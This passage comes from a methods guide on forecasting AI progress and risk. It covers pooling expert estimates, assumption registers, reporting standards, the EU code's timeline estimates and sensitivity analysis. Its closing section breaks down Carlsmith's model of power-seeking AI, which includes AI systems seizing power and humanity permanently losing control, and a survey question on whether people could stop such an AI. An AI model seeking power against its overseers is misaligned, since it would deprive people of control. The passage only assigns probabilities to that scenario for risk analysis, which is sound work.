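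The same problem arises with ranges. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that the doubling time lies between 3 and 4 months, and another that it lies between 8 and 9. Averaging their lower and upper bounds gives 5.5 to 6.5 months. Neither expert believes that range, and an agency relying on it would be confident that it could wait. Averaging the two probability distributions instead puts about half the probability below the break-even of 4.5 months. Hemming and colleagues average the bounds because it is quick and experts understand it, though they acknowledge studies in which it performed badly. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the bounds a severe mistake. In their data, the average of the experts' medians had errors 1.46 times as large as the median of the averaged distributions, so people who want only a best guess should still collect ranges.

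### Experts and inputs that move together

Averaging experts' estimates reduces error only to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) cites the view that dependence between forecasters, through shared sources or education, is among the biggest difficulties in combining their forecasts. If the errors of ten equally accurate experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as accurate as that of 1.8 independent experts, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8. The errors of ten experts who all base their doubling time on METR's chart could easily be that correlated. The analyst can look for such dependence in the experts' written reasons, and should not count their agreement as ten independent confirmations.

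Inputs can also depend on one another. For example, METR's correction for noise in human times lowers H0 and raises D. An analyst who asks for the two inputs separately and then varies them independently will rarely combine a low H0 with a long D, and so will understate the chance of a late date. The analyst can instead ask for H0 first, then for D assuming H0 is 7 hours, and again assuming it is 10.

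### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP illustrates these choices in a large, well-funded survey. Murphy and colleagues listed computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, using citation counts, conference papers, company staff and think-tank pages. They also asked each invitee to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys.

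Most candidates did not take part. Of the 1,640 people on the industry list, 57 participated, as did 96 of the 881 on the policy list. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of respondents. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited but 8 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the proportions invited, and the main results barely changed. This suggests that the imbalance between the groups they measured had little effect, but reweighting cannot show whether the laboratory staff who declined think differently from those who accepted.

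Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, plus a chance of prizes for accuracy. The prizes use proper scoring rules, under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who believes 30 percent expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 30 percent and 0.25 if she reports 50 percent. This incentive fails if only the top few win, because an extreme forecast may then be the best way to stand out. Prizes also don't make people better informed about events that nobody can yet score.

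For quantities, each expert gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the three numbers and average the curves with the survey weights. For the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3 to 34.6 percent. Disagreement between experts accounts for 47 percent of its variance, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. A modeller who took only the median of 18 percent would lose both sources of uncertainty. The pooled distribution is less reliable far from the middle, where no one gave a number and the values depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Pooling also cannot remove an error that most panellists share, such as the tendency Todd found among AI experts to expect slower progress.

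### A risk model built on elicited values

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used elicited numbers to calculate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. They also estimated how each factor would change if criminals had AI systems able to solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried the approach on a single step, the chance that a criminal group develops and deploys malware.

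For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the team used the IDEA protocol with human experts. It approached 43 experts and recruited nine. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving bounds, a confidence level and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. Superforecasters ran the workshop between the two rounds of estimates. Experts estimated the chance that each step of an attack succeeds on the assumption that the previous step had succeeded, so that the team could multiply the probabilities. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the experts did not have to agree or change their first answers.

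Some experts gave odd answers despite the careful procedure. One estimated that, with AI, a factor would be a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same estimate whatever the AI system could do. The experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. Experts whose answers were far from the group average should have given wider ranges, but some gave ranges that were barely wider.

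Murray and colleagues accounted for dependence between factors by drawing all of them from one randomly chosen expert at a time. Suppose one expert thinks AI triples each of the four factors and another thinks it changes none. Drawing by expert multiplies the damage by 81 half the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so the average multiplier is 41. If an expert were chosen separately for each factor, the damage would be multiplied by 81 in only 1 in 16 draws, and the average multiplier would be 16. Drawing by expert preserves the disagreement between experts, but it misses the dependence that arises when one expert is unsure about all four factors for the same reason, such as not knowing how reliable AI agents are.

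The other eight scenarios use estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model prompted to answer as five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The resulting increase in total risk was also lower, in places by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, its answers implied that current AI reduces the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges and so left out the rare, very large losses. They advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions. The ransomware model with human estimates is the better guide to method, though its numbers came from nine volunteers.

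Simulated panels may improve as the underlying AI systems do. Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters did better than a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Questions in those contests resolve within months. Nobody knows how many criminals would use a future AI system, so estimates of that number can't be scored, whether they come from people or simulated panels. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also cites a study in which simulated panels gave higher ratings than people did, the opposite of the error in the ransomware model.

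## Recording assumptions and meeting reporting standards

After defining its outcome and collecting input values, the agency should record where each number came from in an assumption register, a table giving each variable's definition, value, source, uncertainty and history of changes. Without one, a colleague who opens the spreadsheet a year later won't know whether a 5 in one cell is a measurement, an expert's estimate or a placeholder that nobody replaced.

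### A register for the small forecast

A register normally has one row for each variable and one column for each kind of information. The agency's entries are long, so the table below puts the variables across the top instead. The entries are invented, like the numbers in the forecast.

| Register column | D, doubling time | H0, present horizon | H*, target horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Average time in which the 50 percent horizon of the best publicly released system will double over the next two years | Human time of the software tasks on which the best publicly released system passes half its attempts, on 1 December 2026 | A month of skilled work, at 50 percent success on the kind of tasks used for H0 |
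| Value | 5 months | 10 hours | 160 hours |
| Range | 4 to 7 months (80 percent range) | 7 to 14 hours (80 percent range) | None, because it is a definition; alternatives are 80 and 320 hours |
| Source | Second-round average of ten experts | An evaluator's result of 5 hours for 1 July, extended to December with D | Agency decision: four weeks of 40 hours |
| Who chose it | Lead analyst | Data analyst | Head of inspections |
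| What would change it | Two new systems in a row outside the trend lines for 4 and 7 months | A new measurement, or a correction by the evaluator | A change in the projects that the agency inspects |
| Version | 3 (1 December) | 3 (1 December) | 1 (2 November) |

The definitions show that H0 and H* refer to software tasks, although the agency's question covers any skilled project. The register makes this mismatch easy to see but does not resolve it.

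According to the source entries, the analysts used D to extend a July measurement to December, so H0 depends on D. Changing only D to 4 months puts the target 16 months away. But at that pace the 5 hours measured in July would have grown to 11.9 hours by December, which puts the target 15 months away. With a doubling time of 7 months, the correct figure is 30 months instead of 28. The break-even doubling time, below which the agency has to start hiring today, rises from 4.5 to 4.6 months. These differences are small because the analysts extended the measurement by only five months, and an older measurement would make them larger. It would be better to give the July measurement its own row and let the spreadsheet calculate H0 from it and D.

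Recording who chose a value tells readers whom to ask about it and whether the right person chose it. The head of inspections may set H* to suit the agency's duties but should not set D, because D is a question of fact.

Before new evidence arrives, analysts should write down what would lead them to change a value. Once they have seen a surprising result, they can easily find a reason to treat it as an exception.

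The version numbers refer to a log of changes. Suppose that the agency's log looks like this, with every forecast counted from 1 December:

| Version | What changed | Months to target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First values: 6 hours in July, doubling time of 7 months | 28 |
| 2 | The evaluator corrected its July result to 5 hours | 30 |
| 3 | The expert panel's 5 months replaced the old doubling time | 20 |

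The log shows that the only new measurement moved the forecast date two months later, and that the panel's judgement then moved it ten months earlier. An official who saw only the first and last forecasts might conclude that AI had advanced faster than expected. With the log, the official can ask the panel for its reasons.

The register also needs rows for assumptions that have no symbol in the formula, such as steady doubling and the 12 months the agency needs to recruit and train inspectors. Someone must check that the code uses the registered values, since a model's description and its code can differ. If several teams used the same columns, they would have most of the shared record of parameters that Sarma and colleagues propose.

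### Rules for reporting expert judgement

Health researchers have written detailed rules for reporting expert judgement, because decisions about which treatments to fund often depend on it. Iglesias Urrutia, Thompson and Rogowski (2016), in *Reporting guidelines for the use of expert judgement in model-based economic evaluations*, produced 16 criteria for studies that elicit numbers and 11 for Delphi studies that collect qualitative opinions. They invited 50 experts to a two-round online Delphi, and 12 formed the final panel. The panel reached consensus, defined in advance as 75 percent agreement, on what "expert" and "expert elicitation study" mean but apparently not on "expert opinion".

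*Reporting Guidelines for the Use of Expert Judgement in Model-Based Economic Evaluations*, an entry in the EQUATOR Network's library of reporting guidelines for health research, describes the criteria as covering participants, procedure, statistical methods, results, ethics and terminology. The criteria should transfer well to AI forecasts because an economic evaluation of a drug, like the agency's formula, combines measured inputs with ones elicited from experts.

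*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) is a broader reporting guideline for any biomedical study in which a group tries to reach agreement. The team recruited 72 panelists, of whom 58, 54 and 51 completed the first, second and third rounds. They cut 56 draft items to 35, of which 21 concern methods.

Many of the draft items came from a systematic review for the same project, *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (van Zuuren, Fedorowicz and colleagues, 2022). The review listed items that earlier publications had recommended, including the make-up of the panel, the threshold for consensus, the number of rounds, the anonymity of panellists, what they saw between rounds and how many responded each time. The agency's panel uses the IDEA protocol, which does not seek agreement, so it needs no consensus threshold, but the other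 items apply to it directly.

The response count matters most when a panel is small, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues' was. They reported how many people they invited and how many finished. Anyone who cites their ranking of research topics as "the view of experts" should also give those numbers.

### Rules for forecasts and models

EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist published in 2021 for research that forecasts epidemics, covers the whole forecast, whereas the guidelines for panels cover only the elicited inputs. Researchers who follow it state the forecast's purpose and target, whether they made it before or after the events, the data sources, the model's assumptions and how far ahead the forecast extends. They publish the data and code or explain why they can't, and describe the uncertainty in words a lay reader can follow.

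Most of this applies unchanged to AI forecasts. One of the most useful items for AI forecasters is the comparison with a benchmark, a simpler model that a forecast ought to improve on. The agency could compare its forecast of 20 months with the 30 months that a doubling time of 7 months gives. Readers would then see that the panel's expectation of faster progress brings the date forward by ten months.

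The items on accuracy are harder to apply to AI forecasts. Epidemic forecasters often predict next week's cases and can score their predictions within days, while many AI forecasters predict a one-time event years away. They can meet these items only by adding smaller, earlier predictions, such as what the horizon will be in five months.

The Aqua Book, the British government's guide to analysis, focuses more on responsibility for a report than on its content. The Treasury issued the first edition in 2015, after errors in the analysis for a railway franchise led to a review of the models that departments use. The book gives separate roles to the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who carries it out and the person who checks it. The checks should be proportionate to the stakes, and the analysts should tell the commissioner about the assumptions and uncertainty behind the result.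 For the agency, this means the head of inspections sees the register before the forecast and agrees to H* in writing.

Dividing the roles would especially help with AI forecasts, because a single person or small team often builds the model, chooses the inputs and writes the summary. A team of two can at least check each other's entries.

### Words for probabilities

A register holds numbers, but the summary that reaches a minister often holds words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the American intelligence agencies have both fixed what their probability words mean. The intelligence agencies' rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The two scales use many of the same words for different probabilities:

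| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The agency in the earlier example can spend $20 million to avoid a loss of $100 million, so it should prepare if the chance of loss is above 20 percent. If an intelligence analyst calls the loss "unlikely", the agency should prepare, because intelligence analysts use that word for chances of 20 to 45 percent. If a climate scientist calls it "unlikely", the chance could be 5 percent or 30 percent, and the agency can't tell whether to prepare. AI forecasters who use such words should print the number beside them.

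Both organisations also separate probability from confidence. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence supports the rating and how well that evidence agrees. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. The agency might write that the milestone has a 30 percent chance of arriving within two years, then state in a separate sentence that its confidence is low because nearly all the evidence comes from one evaluator.

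Directive 203 also has a rule about assumptions that suits AI forecasts. Analysts must state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it or when it fills a gap in the information. They must explain what would follow if it were wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgement. The register already has an entry for what would change a value, and the rule adds the consequences. For D, the agency would write that a doubling time below 4.6 months means it should already be hiring.

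### The European timeline estimates

None of these rules was written for AI forecasts. One of the nearest things to a reporting standard for them is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how developers of the most advanced AI models can meet their safety duties under the European Union's AI Act. Developers who sign the chapter define tiers for each large-scale risk, such as help with cyberattacks, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires.

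Under point (2)(c) of Measure 1.1, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other developers. Signatories must support them with "justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Measure 1.3 requires a changelog with a version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. Once a model is on the market, signatories also review the whole framework at least once a year.

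The code is voluntary, and the European Commission states that it creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. Developers who do not sign it must show that they comply with the Act in another way. The Commission's AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the code, although following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches of the Act's rules on general-purpose models since enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

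On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the safety topics as model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Timeline estimates are not on that list, so it is too early to know how strictly the AI Office will assess them.

A developer could satisfy the wording of Measure 1.1 by writing "Between one and three years, assuming that current trends continue." Nobody could score that forecast, because it doesn't give the probability that the date falls inside the range. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the code, requires more detail. It is a sample document for developers, with blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the justification, the underlying assumptions and the sources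 of uncertainty. METR presents it as an example and not necessarily as its idea of a good framework.

One of its sample tiers is an AI model with a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If a developer's best model has a horizon of 2 hours on such challenges, reaching 8 hours takes two doublings. The developer can use the agency's doubling times of 4, 5 and 7 months as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and fill in the blanks with 8, 10 and 14 months. This assumes that hacking ability doubles as fast as software ability and that the 2-hour figure is exact. Neither assumption is safe, so the range should be wider. Writing the assumptions beside the percentiles makes this easy to notice.

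The developer's estimate also depends on its own plans for spending and training, which it can change. If it intends to train a much larger model next spring, that decision partly determines the estimated date. Signatories to the code recognise that what they submit about future activities may change. A useful entry would state the plan that the estimate assumes, so that the AI Office could tell a change of plan from a mistaken forecast.

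Another sample tier shows why the register starts with a definition. A model reaches this tier if, half the time, it can complete machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it speeds up the work of machine learning researchers more than twofold. The second condition is ambiguous because the speed-up depends on whether one measures coding, all of a team's work or the resulting progress. A developer could cross the threshold or stay well below it by changing the measure.

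Signatories give the AI Office unredacted access to each new version within five business days of confirming it, so an official can compare this year's estimates with last year's. Outsiders may see only a summary. In a statement published with the *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. A university group or think tank that publishes an AI forecast has no comparable duty.

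### How much researchers report in practice

People may not follow a standard after it is written, though most of the evidence for this comes from outside AI. Michael Drescher and Rachael Edwards of the University of Waterloo checked 296 forest ecology studies, published between 1996 and 2016, that had used expert knowledge. They looked for 15 facts about how the researchers had obtained and used that knowledge. Only 10 percent of the studies reported two thirds of these facts, according to the university's *Environment researchers propose new guidelines for more transparency*.

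The same press release states that over half of the studies "were reporting on just three of the 15 methodological criteria". This could mean that most studies reported on no more than three criteria each, or that only three of the criteria appeared in most studies. The 10 percent figure lacks this ambiguity, so it is safer to quote. Drescher and Edwards counted what the studies reported, so a study that scored badly may still have used sound methods.

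Van Zuuren's review provides weaker evidence on the same problem. Its team found 18 publications that discussed how well researchers report consensus methods, most of which saw room for improvement. Sixteen gave guidance on the composition of the panel and 13 on the threshold for consensus, but only four covered conflicts of interest or funding, and none covered the role of the steering committee. These counts show which items earlier guidance overlooked, but they don't measure how often researchers followed it.

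The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies face a problem much like the agency's. They often have to predict patients' survival well beyond the end of a trial, and different curves fitted to the same few years of data can give very different answers. So they ask doctors which predictions are plausible. Forsyth (2025) and three colleagues looked for cases where researchers had used a structured procedure to collect these judgments. They found six published studies and four submissions to NICE, the body that advises on which treatments England's health service should fund. They graded each on 13 elements, from the number of experts to how the results were used.

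Most of the six studies reported the number of experts and the quantity they were estimating. Two studies described their experts in particular detail, including how many patients they treated in a typical month. None of the studies included the experts' declarations of conflicts of interest, and two did not explain how they had combined the answers. Only one of the four company submissions explained how it had combined the answers, and none described how the company had selected its experts.

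Good reporting mattered because companies and researchers had put considerable effort into obtaining the experts' estimates. Even so, only three of the six studies used the experts' probability distributions in their calculations. The other three used the answers only to rule out implausible curves. One submission compared its curves with the doctors' most likely values and seems to have ignored their ranges.

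The sample of ten is small, and Forsyth's team worked only from public documents, so some missing details may be in confidential appendices. Outside readers still cannot see those details, and the AI Office's private access to developers' estimates will create the same problem. All six studies appeared between 2019 and 2023, at least three years after Iglesias Urrutia and colleagues published their criteria. The review did not test the studies against those criteria, but it suggests that publishing a checklist changes little unless a journal, funder or regulator asks for it.

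Some AI forecasters already report how many of the people they approached took part, which the medical studies left out. The LEAP panel's organisers and Murray and colleagues both published this figure, but theirs are large, funded projects. An individual's forecast on a blog may come with no such record, and no editor will ask for one.

### Does a register make guesses look rigorous?

A number in a table with a version and a named source looks more reliable than the same number in an email. The register's doubling time of 5 months would look just as reliable if the ten experts had all read the same chart and repeated its trend. Forsyth's team similarly warns that good reporting is not the same as good method, and its gradings don't show whether the doctors' estimates were right.

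Forsyth's team notes that people tend to dismiss expert judgements as "best guesses" because they can't see how the experts reached them. A register lets readers check whether a number came from a careful procedure or really was a guess.

The register is useful only if its authors record weak sources as weak. In the invented example of a research team that codes with AI, the model assumes that progress grows with the square root of the team's work. The entry for that assumption should read "modeller's guess, no data", which would rightly lower readers' trust in the result. A column for the kind of evidence, with entries such as "measured", "elicited" and "guessed", makes such rows easy to find. The summary should mention any guess that the conclusion depends on, since few officials will open the register.

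Overly precise figures also make a forecast look more rigorous than it is. If the panel's average came out at 4.87 months, the register should keep that value for the calculation, but the summary should give "about 5 months" and the range. Authors can also fill in a register after running the model to defend a result they already like, for example by choosing a range for D that stops just short of the break-even value. Dated versions make this visible if the ranges were fixed before the model was run. An analyst who sends the register to a colleague before the run can prove that the ranges came first.

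A neat assumptions register can also distract from what is missing. Documenting ten inputs well does not help if the modeller never considered that growth might speed up. Reviewers should therefore look for missing assumptions as well as check the listed ones.

### Keeping the work in proportion

The other common objection is that meeting the standards takes too much work. A researcher working alone cannot answer 35 items about a panel, 19 about a forecast and 16 about an elicitation. If publishing a forecast required all of them, large companies and institutes could comply more easily, while independent forecasters who might have challenged them would stop publishing.

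The standards already partly allow for this. Under the Aqua Book, checking should match the stakes. In the European code, Samwald and colleagues state that documentation should be detailed in proportion to the risk, and that smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply. Researchers can also skip items about methods they haven't used. For example, someone who extrapolates a published trend without consulting experts can leave out both guidelines for expert panels.

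Recording an input usually takes far less work than obtaining it. An expert panel takes weeks, but writing down who took part, what they saw and how the analyst averaged their answers takes perhaps a few hours if done at the time. Reconstructing these facts a year later may be impossible. The medical studies that left out their method of combining answers already had the experts' answers, and describing the method would have taken only a few more sentences.

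A small team can also save effort by documenting some variables in less detail than others. The agency's choice changes at a doubling time of 4.6 months, which is inside the panel's range of 4 to 7 months, so the row for D deserves a full entry, including the experts' reasons. For H*, a definition and the name of the person who approved it are enough until the agency's duties change. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the modeller may not know in advance which ones matter. They can begin by recording a value and a source for each, then complete the entries for the inputs that tests show affect the result.

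## Testing sensitivity to the input values

The agency now has a value, a range and a source for each input, but it doesn't know how much the forecast depends on each one. To find out, its analysts run a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs and recalculate the forecast. It makes sense to start with the simplest version, which takes a few minutes with a calculator, since the most elaborate needs thousands of computer runs.

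The analysts test doubling times D of 3, 5 and 7 months and present horizons H0 of 5, 10 and 20 hours. These ranges are deliberately wider than the register's (4 to 7 months and 7 to 14 hours) because the experts may have been overconfident.

### One input at a time

The analysts first hold the present horizon, H0, at 10 hours, which is 4 doublings short of the 160-hour target. The forecast reaches the target in 12 months if the doubling time, D, is 3 months and in 28 months if D is 7. They then hold D at 5 months. If H0 is 5 hours, the target is 5 doublings and 25 months away, and if H0 is 20 hours, it is 3 doublings and 15 months away. Changing D moves the date by 16 months and changing H0 moves it by 10, so the agency should work on the estimate of D first.

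This test needs few model runs and is easy to explain, but it leaves out every case where two inputs are wrong at once. The analysts have tried 5 of the 9 possible combinations. With ten inputs at three values each, they would try 21 combinations out of 59,049. Andrea Saltelli and other specialists in sensitivity analysis have long criticised published studies for stopping here, because a model can behave quite differently in the untested combinations.

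### All the combinations

With two inputs, the analysts can simply calculate the rest:

| Months to target | H0 = 5 hours | H0 = 10 hours | H0 = 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 3 months | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| D = 5 months | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| D = 7 months | 35 | 28 | 21 |

The range is now 9 to 35 months, compared with 12 to 28 when only D changed. The two inputs also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the table, raising H0 from 5 to 20 hours brings the target 6 months closer if D is 3 and 14 months closer if D is 7, because it removes two doublings and each doubling takes D months.

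A table like this doesn't show how likely each cell is. The 9-month and 35-month corners matter only if their input values can occur together, and here they probably can. METR's noise correction lowers H0 and raises D, which moves the forecast towards the 35-month corner. The register's H0 was calculated with D, so a shorter doubling time raises H0 and moves the forecast towards the 9-month corner. If short doubling times always came with low horizons, and long ones with high horizons, the forecast would stay between 15 and 21 months.

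### The value at which the choice changes

An official may not care whether the answer is 20 months or 25. For her, the useful number is the break-even value.

Suppose the agency discovers that its inspectors need new legal powers, so that preparation takes 24 months instead of 12. It can start the ordinary procedure today, or it can pay more to borrow trained inspectors from another regulator. The ordinary procedure is fast enough only if the target is at least 24 months away. With H0 at 10 hours, that means

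D × 4 = 24, so D = 6 months

The agency can use the ordinary procedure if the horizon doubles more slowly than every 6 months, but it needs the borrowed inspectors if the horizon doubles faster. In the base case, the ordinary procedure would be four months late.

The panel's range contains this break-even too, so better evidence on D still has a value of information. But the break-even for one input depends on the others. For D, it is 4.8 months if the present horizon is 5 hours and 8 months if the horizon is 20 hours. An analyst who tells the official only that "the answer changes at 6" has therefore again varied one input at a time. The target arrives before month 24 in six of the table's nine cases and after it in the other three.

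### A productivity estimate with other inputs

Economists carried out a version of this exercise publicly in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated that year, Acemoglu (2025) estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Acemoglu put the share at 4.6 percent and the saving at 14.4 percent, which gives a gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

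Both numbers are themselves products. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split the formula into four inputs and read the evidence on three of them differently:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel: low | Baseline | High | Annual gain if only this input leaves the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% | 0.21 to 0.78 points |
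| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% | 0.31 to 1.09 points |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% | 0.46 to 0.68 points |
| Labour's share of the costs | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% | not varied |
| Annual gain in productivity growth | 0.07 points | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 1.24 points | |

The same formula gives results that differ by a factor of almost 19, depending on the input values. The baseline is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Exposure accounts for a factor of 3 of that difference, profitability for 2.2 and the saving for 1.5.

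Varying one input at a time (last column) never gives a result below 0.21, although the low inputs together give 0.07. When inputs are multiplied, each one looks moderately important on its own, and extreme results appear only when several are low or high together. Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 their median, but they calculated it from one chosen set of inputs rather than by sampling from a distribution, so it shouldn't be read as having an even chance of being too high.

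Once the inputs are separate, a reader can check the source of each. The 23 percent for profitability comes from research on computer vision at current prices. The same research implies that about half of the exposed vision tasks will be worth automating in ten years if computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they fall by 50 percent a year. Keeping 23 percent therefore assumes that AI gets no cheaper for a decade, which was hard to defend even in 2024. The evidence on labour savings is more evenly balanced. Aghion and Bunel averaged three studies, with gains of about 56 percent for programmers, 40 percent for analysts and 25 percent for customer service staff. Acemoglu left out the programmers because the task in that study was so narrow, and for customer service staff used the 14 percent they gained in their first month. His 27 percent is the average of 40 and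 14.

The 60 percent figure for exposure is weaker than it looks because it comes from research that rated the abilities a job needs, while the estimates near 20 percent come from rating its tasks. The largest difference between the two forecasts is therefore partly a difference in what "exposed" means, which varying the number cannot resolve.

Small revisions to an input also change the result. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the abstract of the April 2024 draft, which gave 0.71 percent. A saving of 27 percent and a labour share of 57 percent reproduce that figure. The later product of these two inputs, 14.4 percent, implies a labour share of about 53 percent if the saving stayed the same, so a change of four points in one input would explain the whole revision.

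Later estimates have not settled the disagreement. Acemoglu expects even the low estimate to be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, repeat the range of 0.07 to 1.24 and call the middle figure a lower bound, because that figure leaves out AI's possible help in producing new ideas. According to *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares the methods, Anthropic put records of how people use its Claude models into the same framework and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. This third set of inputs comes from a company that sells AI and would need the same checks as the other two.

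### Drawing from distributions

Low and high values don't show how likely the values between them are. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. For example, drawing 4.2 months for D and 13 hours for H0 gives 15.2 months to the target. Together, the results form a distribution for the outcome.

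Suppose the agency gives D a bell curve whose middle 80 percent runs from 3 to 7 months. It gives H0 a curve that is bell-shaped when measured in doublings, and whose middle 80 percent runs from 5 to 20 hours. The middle 80 percent of the forecasts then runs from about 11 to 30 months. The target arrives before month 24 in about 72 percent of the draws, and the official can weigh that number against the cost of borrowing inspectors.

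With 1,000 draws, the 72 percent would vary by a point or so by chance. More draws would reduce this variation, but not the error from a badly chosen distribution. For instance, the bell curve for D produces a meaningless negative doubling time about once in 1,500 draws. That hardly matters here, but in other models a single absurd draw can dominate the average.

Drawing the inputs separately also assumes that they are unrelated. Depending on the formula, this assumption can distort the result, as it does in the best-known example in AI forecasting.

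### Six uncertain probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, called his probabilities for these steps subjective and unstable.

| Step | Probability | Total risk if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
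| Powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
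| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1 percent. The last column shows the total after raising one step at a time to 100 percent, and it never exceeds 13 percent. But when Carlsmith entered a high estimate for every step at once, the result was about 40 percent, a total that requires only 86 percent on each step.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall probability estimate to more than 10 percent. The updated report lists the six old probabilities beside the new estimate, so readers can't tell which of the six changed.

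Suppose the probabilities are themselves uncertain, so that each of the two 40 percent steps is equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent, while the other four stay fixed. The four equally likely combinations give total risks of 0.3, 2.2, 2.2 and 15.7 percent. Three of these are well below 5 percent, but the average of all four is still 5.1 percent. As long as the uncertain steps are independent, spreading out each input around the same mean leaves the average total risk unchanged and puts most cases below it.

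If the probabilities of the two steps are linked, the average changes. For example, both might be high if AI systems are hard to understand and low if they are not. The total risk would then be either 0.3 or 15.7 percent, and the average would rise to 8 percent. Carlsmith also tried sampling, and noted that it narrowed the range somewhat but missed certain correlations.

In 2022 a health economist did something similar with real answers, asking readers of online forums interested in AI risk for their own probabilities on a modified version of the six steps. Forty-two replied. The probabilities were conditional on such AI being invented, with no deadline, so the totals are not comparable with Carlsmith's 5 percent. The economist then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by taking each step's probability from a randomly chosen respondent. The risk was under 3 percent in about half of them. The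 headline figure, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6 percent.

The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6 percent, so the drop to 1.6 percent came from the choice of average, not from new evidence about AI. The arithmetic mean is the relevant number for deciding how much to pay for protection against a single catastrophe, provided that the forecasts are possible states of the world and the weights are right. The spread is useful for deciding whether to pay for research into which of those states is the actual one. Here the most informative step was whether people could still stop an AI system that was trying to take power. Respondents who considered themselves experts were much more pessimistic about that step than other respondents.

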